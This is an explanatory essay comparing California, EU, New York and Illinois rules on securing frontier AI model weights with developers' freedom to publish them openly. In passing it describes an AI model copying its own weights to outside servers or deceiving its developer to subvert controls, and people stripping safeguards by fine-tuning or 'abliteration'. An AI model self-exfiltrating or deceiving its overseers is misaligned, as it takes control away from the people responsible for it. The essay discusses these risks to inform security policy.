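# Legal duties to secure AI model weights and the developer's freedom to publish them

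## What is the difference between securing model weights and publishing them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of weights, which are usually called parameters in European Union texts. Several laws now require the developers of the most capable models to protect their weights from theft and leaks, or to state publicly how they do so. In many cases, these developers are also allowed to publish the same weights online for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all done this.

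### What a holder of the weights can do

Model weights are data on a disk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that much later writing builds on, says the largest models take up terabytes. Weights are valuable because they are expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which anyone who copies the file avoids. Running a finished model costs far less, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Apart from computing power, a holder needs only the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer that from the weights.

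*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, treats access to a model's weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. This is right for most purposes, but someone who has the weights can only run, copy and alter the model, and cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. The weights also don't contain all of the developer's know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, treat that know-how as a separate asset that is harder to secure than weights because it is spread over code, documents and people's memories. They add that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

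Most people who use an AI model never hold its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the provider's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access. It starts with models that no outside user can interact with and ends with models whose weights, data and code are all public. Chat applications and APIs fall in between, and some APIs let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). Open-weight release sits between APIs and fully public models. People often call it "open source", but this is usually inaccurate. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without training code and under a restrictive licence.

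For security, the important division on this scale is between API access and downloadable weights. A provider that runs the model itself can watch for abuse, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run the model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably no way of noticing.

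### Four ways for weights to reach other people

Model weights can leave a developer's control through theft, a leak, limited sharing with partners, or open-weight release. These routes can differ in who decides, who gains access, and which version they get.

| | Who decides | Who gains access | Which version gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An outsider or insider with no right to the weights | The thief, and anyone the thief passes them to | Whatever the thief can reach, possibly an unfinished one |
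| Leak | Anyone but the developer, or nobody in the case of an accident | The public | Whatever copy the source of the leak had |
| Limited sharing | The developer | Chosen auditors, partners or customers | The developer's choice |
| Open-weight release | The developer | The public | The developer's choice, normally the finished model |

The last column deserves more attention because a thief may take a version of the model that the developer never chose to release. Developers save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), and a raw checkpoint may predate the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends protecting every stage, but predicts that attackers will go first for the weights produced by this later training. *Certified Safe* adds that a thief can take a model that nobody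 has yet put to use. A developer who publishes can test the version it has chosen and hold back the others.

Model weights can leak without being stolen, so the record can include leaks but no confirmed thefts. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is fairly weak evidence that none has happened, since a competent thief would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

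*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists another way weights can leave the developer's control, in which the model copies its own weights to an outside server. No one at the developer chooses this either, so it would belong in the same category as theft under a law on weight security.

Sharing weights with a limited group can improve safety. Bengio and colleagues describe how a developer can give auditors full access before a release, or release a model in stages to larger and larger groups, which can help find faults before the model is widely available. But each recipient who holds a copy is another possible source of a leak. The same problem exists on a smaller scale inside the company, because many teams work on a model. To address this, Google DeepMind grants access only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it.

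Whether theft or publication of model weights does more harm depends on the model and the thief. Theft is clearly less bad in one respect, because a thief who keeps the weights to himself gives only one more party access, while publication gives it to everyone. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary could remove the safeguards and redistribute the modified model at scale, and that theft by a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead. Bengio and colleagues add that closed models are on average more capable than published ones, and that a thief does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company.

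### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards, because each download creates a complete and independent copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, regard this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the subject. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people look for models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. Anyone more determined will find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

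Publishing weights also makes a model harder to repair. If a hosted model has a dangerous flaw, the provider can fix it once for every user. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues mention an allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

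In all these respects, a leak is the same as a deliberate release, and it is just as permanent. Limited sharing differs from both because the developer still knows who has the copies and may have contracts with the recipients.

### Why safeguards come off

A hosted model's safeguards are partly in its weights and partly outside them. User monitoring and any external filters on requests and answers run on the provider's servers, so someone who obtains the weights does not get them. The weights do retain the model's training to refuse certain requests, but this training changes behaviour much more than knowledge. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* explains that a safety-trained model very rarely uses its dangerous capabilities but still has them. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful examples until it uses those capabilities again.

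A cruder method, abliteration, removes a model's refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". That number shows how common the practice is but is only weak evidence of harm, since a small model without refusals may contain no dangerous information. Ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, according to research cited by both Özcan and colleagues and Tse and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often failed to detect the change.

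Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, went somewhat further than the evidence when he told CBS News that the safeguards of an open-weight model are effectively meaningless. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which gives an attacker less to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They also report OpenAI's finding that even deliberately corrupted versions of its gpt-oss models, which it published in August 2025, did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But this was the company's own test, the models are now more than a year old, and Bengio and colleagues say that how well such techniques hold up against real attackers remains a key gap in the evidence. The largest open-weight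 models also take substantial hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. However, one such actor can pass a modified copy on to everyone else.

Bengio and colleagues note that attempts to get around the safeguards on closed models still succeed at a high rate. Unlike with published weights, though, the provider has a chance to see an attempt and respond to it.

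### What publication is good for

One reason to publish weights is research. Some work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) requires the weights themselves, not just the answers an API returns. Tse and colleagues also value publication because it lets outsiders check a developer's claims and imitate real attackers with the tools those attackers would use. They concede that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training. Having more people examine a model makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a given flaw.

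A second benefit is that people can run a published model locally. A clinic can run one on its own computers without sending patients' notes to another company. People without a reliable internet connection can also use one, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can fine-tune one.

The economic argument for publishing weights is that it increases competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, argues that open weights let start-ups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, push prices down, and save customers from depending on a single supplier. Several signatories sell the chips and cloud services used to run such models, which is a reason for caution but does not refute their argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive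 of Anthropic, did not sign and sells access to closed models, yet in a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July he accepted much of the argument and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models in particular and had to reason by analogy from open-source software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that closed models also have a place in a healthy market, since full control gives their providers a strong incentive to invest.

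The two camps disagree mainly about defence. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and a case from July 2026 supports this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its guardrails blocked the work. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Amodei doubts that the argument applies generally. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face episode shows that a closed model can fail a defender who needs it, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, and the balance may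 well differ between computer security and biology.

### Three kinds of legal duty

Laws on weight security can impose three different duties, which are often confused. A duty to protect requires security measures. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable models, describes these as cyber, personnel and physical controls against theft and leaks. A duty to disclose requires the developer to state how it protects the weights, however good that protection is. On its own, this is a much lighter demand, because a developer with poor security can comply by describing it accurately. A duty to report incidents applies only once something has gone wrong. For example, signatories to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

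RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once the model is public, so a duty to protect those weights no longer serves a practical purpose, whatever the statute's wording. A duty to disclose can continue because the developer will usually have other models that it still guards. Publishing a model is not a security incident in any ordinary sense, although someone's later use of the model might be a reportable one.

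The puzzle is greatest for the duty to protect, because the law may require a developer to guard weights that the developer is free to publish the next day. If the danger is that strangers will have the weights, it is not obvious why the developer's consent should reduce it.

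## What do current laws require, and does the duty end when the weights are published?

In California, a developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has a legal duty to secure them. The same is true in the European Union for companies that have signed its code of practice. The EU's AI Act also binds companies that have not signed, and it does not state that publication ends the duty, although its wording leaves room to argue that it does. These laws can be compared by whom they bind, what those developers must protect, what they must do, and what ends the duty.

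### Whom California's SB 53 binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards that total.

The part about weights is narrower and applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold but sold very little would have no duty to describe how it secures the weights, though it would still have to publish a shorter report on each model it deploys. The revenue test reduces the reporting burden on young companies, but their weights would be just as useful to a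 thief.

The law mostly doesn't cover people who download published weights either. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. On the most natural reading, someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a few machines does not meet this requirement, and does not take on the duty by having the weights.

### What a large developer must do

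A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", and publish it on its website. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This wording covers theft and tampering by employees as well as hackers, but it doesn't mention unauthorised use. An intruder who ran the model on the company's own servers without copying or changing anything would arguably fall outside it, although the same law's definition of a safety incident includes unauthorised access.

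SB 53 sets no security standard. It does not require encryption, background checks or protection against any particular kind of attacker. Developers must describe their own security practices, and because the law also requires them to "comply with" what they describe, it creates a duty to protect as well as a duty to disclose. Each developer chooses what that duty to protect includes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers define their own protocols, publish them, and "then they will have to follow them".

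### What "unreleased" means

The California Legislature defined "model weight" but not "unreleased." This leaves some doubt about whether a model's weights count as unreleased when the public can use the model but not download it, as is the case with most of the leading commercial models.

A model sold through an API arguably counts as released. SB 53 requires a developer that deploys a new model to publish a report giving the model's "release date", and deployment includes selling access through an API. If "unreleased" is read the same way, the duty to secure the weights would end on the day the model went on sale.

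That reading is hard to defend, and the better view is that weights remain unreleased for as long as the developer only hosts them. In the security provision, "unreleased" describes the weights, which API customers never receive. A thief would gain at least as much from copying a successful commercial model as one still in the laboratory. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and a duty that lapsed when a model became commercially valuable would do little for public safety.

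The duty to secure weights ends once the developer puts them online for anyone to download, because they are no longer unreleased. The framework must still cover unpublished versions of the same model, such as a raw checkpoint or a version without safety training, and the developer's other frontier models. SB 53 attaches some conditions to publishing, but these are separate from the duty to guard the weights beforehand.

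The duty is less clear when a developer shares weights without publishing them. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so it would be odd to treat weights as released because an auditor has a copy. A commercial customer that receives a copy to run on its own servers is a harder case. The public still can't get the weights, which suggests that the duty continues, but the developer has released them to the customer.

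The other case is a leak. If an employee posts the weights on a file-sharing site, the developer has not released them, so on a literal reading it would have to keep securing them. This would do almost nothing to protect the leaked version. In practice, it would be more useful to ask whether the developer had followed its framework before the leak.

### When the word entered the bill

The bill's history suggests that "unreleased" was part of the duty from the start, rather than a late concession to companies that publish their models. SB 53 began in January 2025 without the transparency duties. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added them in July, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported at the time. The text of 8 July already referred to "unreleased model weights", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's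 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

The committee doesn't seem to have attached much importance to the adjective, because its July analysis leaves it out and summarises the security provision as protecting "model weights". The drafters may have thought it obvious that nobody needs to guard a file already available to everyone, but the omission is weak evidence of what they intended.

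Legislators changed the words around "unreleased" much more. The July text required developers to describe "in specific detail" their cybersecurity practices and how they secured unreleased weights. The text of 5 September, which the committee examined in a second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), required them only to describe how they approached practices to secure those weights. It dropped the requirement for specific detail and no longer covered developers' cybersecurity in general. For example, the July wording arguably covered a company's protection of its training code, but the final wording covers this only where it helps to protect weights.

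The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. The September text was stricter in one respect, because it also required developers to "comply with" them. "Implement" might have been enough to make it unlawful for a developer not to follow its own protocol, but the addition removes most of the doubt.

### What happens when a developer breaks its own framework

A large frontier developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only California's Attorney General can bring the case. The September amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

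$1 million is a small sum for these companies. It is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that just meets the threshold, and about one seventy-eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The total penalty could be larger, because SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer promised to encrypt every stored copy of its weights and left 50 copies unencrypted, the Attorney General could perhaps allege 50 violations, and the developer would surely argue that there was only one.

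A more basic weakness is that the law gives cautious developers a reason to make vague promises. A precise promise is easier to break, and easier for a prosecutor to prove broken. A developer that commits to checking access rights every month therefore takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate access controls", even if its security is better.

Developers can also revise their frameworks. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. These provisions don't prevent it from weakening its security commitments. It may also redact published documents to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, provided that it describes the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. Some redaction is reasonable, since a complete account of a company's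 defences would help attackers, but it may leave outsiders unable to tell what the company has promised.

Enforcement therefore depends heavily on employees reporting violations. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A case is probably most likely to come from a member of the security team who knows that the company has stopped following its framework. Later amendments removed this protection for contractors, which matters because outside firms often do security work.

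SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The same $1 million limit applies.

### A theft that California need not hear about

Under the July text, any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any unauthorised change or removal, would have been a critical safety incident. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of sensitive technical details as an example of what companies would have to report. Under the final law, such an event is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within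 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

This is a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and the company noticed the next morning, this provision would not require the company to tell California, because no one had been hurt. If someone used the stolen model in an attack two years later and people died, the theft would become reportable, long after a warning would have been most useful.

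Another part of the definition might cover some cases in which the model copies itself. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It applies even if no one is injured, but it doesn't cover an ordinary theft by a person.

SB 53's whistleblower section defines an incident more broadly, including weight theft that leads to loss of property. That definition only helps identify which employees the law protects and does not require the company to report anything. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these won't reliably show how often model weights are stolen.

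### Whom the EU rules bind

The EU has two layers of rules. The first is Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue and applies to companies that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

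The second layer is the Code of Practice, whose security provisions are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated the threshold.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the voluntary Code as operational guidance for complying with the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Act's obligations for the most advanced models apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

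### What signatories must protect, and against whom

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters are already available for download. For other models, it lasts until their parameters "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

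Each signatory first sets a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defences should be able to stop. The Code requires the goal to include outside attackers who don't work for a state. At a minimum, a signatory must plan for a group with roughly the abilities of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The group already has substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the target. This minimum closely follows RAND's description of the third of its five classes of attacker.

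The goal must also cover insiders. These can be disgruntled employees, senior managers or spies who have taken a job at the company. The Code's definition also includes accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

The Code is less specific about state attackers. It requires signatories to consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The developer of a leading model would find it difficult to argue that a hostile intelligence service is not an expected attacker. But the Code doesn't state this outright, and it sets a minimum budget and skill only for criminals, which leaves developers the most discretion over state attackers, where the potential loss is greatest.

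### The measures for unreleased parameters

An appendix to the Code lists security measures, including some specifically for unreleased parameters. The signatory keeps a secure register of every device and location where it stores these parameters. It controls access to those devices and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It encrypts the parameters in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip. It decrypts the parameters only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, which keeps no copy once the power is off.

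Weights are most exposed while a model is running, because ordinary processors can't work on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. For this stage, the Code recommends confidential computing "as appropriate". Confidential computing runs the model in a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't easily look into. Signatories also restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices.

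The signatory must also explicitly approve each person and program with access to the parameters, require more than a password for that access, and review the approvals at least every six months. It limits how much data can leave through any interface connected to the parameters, which slows the extraction of a very large file. Employees and contractors who could obtain access undergo background checks. The signatory also runs models in isolated environments, which makes it harder for them to copy themselves elsewhere.

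Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Some flexibility is sensible, because a fixed list would soon be out of date and the companies' computer systems differ greatly. The drawback is that two signatories can both comply while using quite different defences.

In the EU, unlike in California, a regulator sees the details. Before placing a model on the market, the signatory prepares a report containing its security goal, all its security measures and a justification for any departure from the list, and gives it to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive material removed. A Californian framework allows more outside scrutiny, at least where the developer hasn't redacted it, but the EU report gives a regulator a much better basis for judging how good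 the security is.

The Code is also stricter about incidents. Its reporting rules list the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It does not list the theft of weights, so the clearest duty to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone comes from the voluntary Code.

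### How the end point works in the Code

Commitment 6 in the European Commission's text defines when the duty ends more clearly than California's SB 53, which uses only the word "unreleased". Selling access through an API doesn't end the commitment, because customers can't download the parameters. Neither does giving a copy to an auditor or a business partner. The commitment also covers the case where a developer retires a model and deletes every copy, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly address.

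The commitment seems to end separately for each version of a model, though some uncertainty remains. The measures in the Code's appendix apply to "unreleased model parameters", and under the glossary the relevant version depends on context. But the glossary also defines "model" broadly enough to include several versions, among them those with few or no safeguards, so someone could argue that publishing one version ends the commitment for all of them. That would be a strange result, since the unpublished versions may be more dangerous.

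The Code also doesn't specify who has to make the parameters available. Read literally, it would end the signatory's commitment even if a thief posted them online for public download. A literal reading of SB 53 seems to lead to the opposite result, because the developer still hasn't released the leaked weights. The Code's result is more realistic. But the end of the commitment shouldn't excuse the signatory from responsibility for the leak, since the commitment was in force when the security failed.

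### Does the AI Act itself have an end point?

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act sets no end point for the cybersecurity duty and makes no exception for models with published weights. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Read literally, the article requires the provider of such a model to ensure adequate cybersecurity both before and after publication.

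The word "adequate" softens this duty considerably. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, explains the provision and lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers providers should consider. It refers to protection over the model's entire life "if appropriate". After publication, a provider can reasonably claim that adequate protection no longer requires any secrecy, because the file is already public.

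But cybersecurity involves more than keeping the weights secret. An attacker might still replace the official download with a version that contains a hidden flaw. Many developers also keep running their published models for paying customers, and an attacker could interfere with that service. The duty in Article 55 covers the model and its physical infrastructure, so it could still require protection against both. On this reading, publication greatly reduces the duty but does not end it.

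A signatory is in a stronger position because it can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and Commitment 6 states when the duty ends. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by other adequate means. It could cite Commitment 6 as evidence of what experts, and a Commission that endorsed the Code, regard as sufficient. This is a good argument, but a court might not accept it, because the Code can't amend the Act and the court would begin with Article 55.

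The EU AI Act allows larger fines than California's law, up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission's power to enforce the Act against these providers began in August 2026, and that month it requested information about security practices. A request for information collects evidence and is not a finding that a company broke the law, so it doesn't settle whether the duty continues after the weights are published.

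### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, which was worded differently from California's law, required large developers to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections for frontier models "within the large developer's control". Under that wording, the duty does not clearly end when the weights are published, because the developer still controls its own copies.

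Legislators have since amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53. If the duty in force from January covers "unreleased" weights, publication will end it as in California. If it still depends on the developer's control, a developer would have to argue, like a non-signatory in the EU, that reasonable protection for a public file is very little. Whether publication ends the duty under Illinois's SB 315 also depends on how the final text describes the weights or models that a developer must secure.

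### The California and EU duties compared

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk that have signed the Code | All providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations |
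| What they must protect | "Unreleased model weights" of frontier models | Models and their physical infrastructure, with specific measures for unreleased parameters | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| What they must do | Publish a framework that describes their security practices, and comply with it | Set a security goal, carry out the listed measures or equivalents, and report them to the AI Office | Ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity |
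| What ends the duty | Release of the weights, though the law does not define "unreleased" | Public availability of the parameters for download, or secure deletion | No stated end; publication probably removes the need for secrecy but not for all protection |

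## What must a developer do before it may publish its weights?

A developer does not need a government's permission to publish model weights in the EU or, in ordinary circumstances, in the United States, but it may have to meet certain conditions first. US federal law sets no conditions. California requires the developer to publish a report on the model before releasing it. The EU's Code of Practice allows release only after the developer has judged the model's risks acceptable.

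### The EU: release after a risk judgment

The EU rules apply to free downloads as well as paid services. Under the AI Act, releasing a model for free can still count as placing it on the market if the company acts in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's preamble lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market.

A company that has signed the Code must first identify the systemic risks, or very large-scale harms, that the model might create. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and large-scale manipulation. The company must then test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Finally, it must compare the results with the criteria it set in its safety framework and decide whether to go ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out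 these steps commitment by commitment.

These criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss a model's abilities and people may get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed.

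The same model can pass this test as a hosted service and fail it as a download. Suppose a model could give a beginner real help with a biological weapon, but its developer has trained it to refuse and watches for suspicious accounts. The developer might reasonably accept the remaining risk while it controls access. After publication, the developer can't monitor people who run their own copies, and they can train the model to stop refusing.

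A signatory that already sells access to a model should therefore assess it again before publishing the weights. The Code doesn't appear to single out this case, but it requires a new assessment when the circumstances that made the risk acceptable no longer hold, and the loss of monitoring would usually be such a change. The assessment should come before publication because the Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include restricting use and withdrawing the model from the market, and neither affects copies that people have already downloaded.

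The report that the signatory sends to the EU's AI Office before release must also cover these risks, but the signatory does not have to wait for approval. The developer sets the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the decision, so a company keen to publish has an incentive to be lenient with itself. Having to give a regulator its reasoning in writing restrains it. The European Commission can now also examine models and order recalls, although a recall of published weights would come too late to do much good.

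The rule is less explicit for companies that have not signed, such as Meta. The AI Act requires them to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't expressly require them to find those risks acceptable before release. A company would still struggle to argue that it had mitigated a serious risk if it published the weights knowing that others would remove its safeguards. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

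### Why the EU's open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from the duties to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Many open-weight models would not qualify because their licences restrict what users may do.

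The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act's preamble treats open-source release as a form of transparency, which can replace some paperwork because people can examine the model themselves. But transparency does not make a dangerous model safe, so the preamble does not treat it as sufficient reason to exempt such a model. The preamble also says developers may find it harder to comply after an open-source release, which is partly why it calls for early notice to the AI Office.

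This distinction is sound, though publication has some value for safety as well as for transparency. The Code reflects this in a small way, since signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and may do so by publishing the weights.

### California, New York and Illinois: release after disclosure

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but it does not ban releasing a dangerous model. The law defines deployment broadly enough to include putting weights online for others to copy and modify. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part.

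SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, so a developer could in principle report that its model posed a serious risk and publish the weights the same day. The report would embarrass the company and might help someone sue it later.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, which must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a company promises in its framework not to publish the weights of any model that passes a certain danger threshold, it breaks the law by publishing them. California can therefore enforce a risk judgment, but only one the company has chosen to adopt.

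New York came close to adopting a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban. Later amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 appear to have removed New York's ban. If so, New York will also allow release after disclosure when the Act takes effect. Illinois's SB 315 does the same unless its final text makes release depend on a finding about risk.

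### US federal policy: release free

The federal government has considered restricting open weights and has so far decided against it. In 2023, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the question. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised against restricting the weights of models then available. The NTIA assessed how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It also found too little evidence to rule out restrictions permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. That advice is now more than two years old and concerned much weaker models, so the report's method is a better guide today than its conclusion.

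President Trump's administration has gone further in favour of open weights. In an order signed in June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

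On 4 August, officials told developers that even these voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reported that staff from Meta and Nvidia, among other companies, were involved in the discussions. The White House has not published the testing framework, so its contents are known only from people who attended its briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

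This seems backwards. A developer cannot recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for them than for hosted models. According to Axios, the framework also calls for secure storage, limited staff access and detailed access logs during the 30 days. Neither the tests nor these security measures apply to a developer that plans to publish its weights, even though those weights are as secret as a hosted model's until release.

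The administration has some reasons for the exemption. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models and would be unlikely to submit them to the U.S. government, so a test for open models might mainly burden their American competitors. Government experts can also download and test any open model after its release, which would at least help them warn potential victims. Neither reason removes the need to find serious dangers before release.

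The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said officials were considering adding open-weight models to the framework later. By late November there was no sign of a change. *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, in The Straits Times, quotes a White House official describing strong support for open-weight models as the administration's "clear and long-standing policy".

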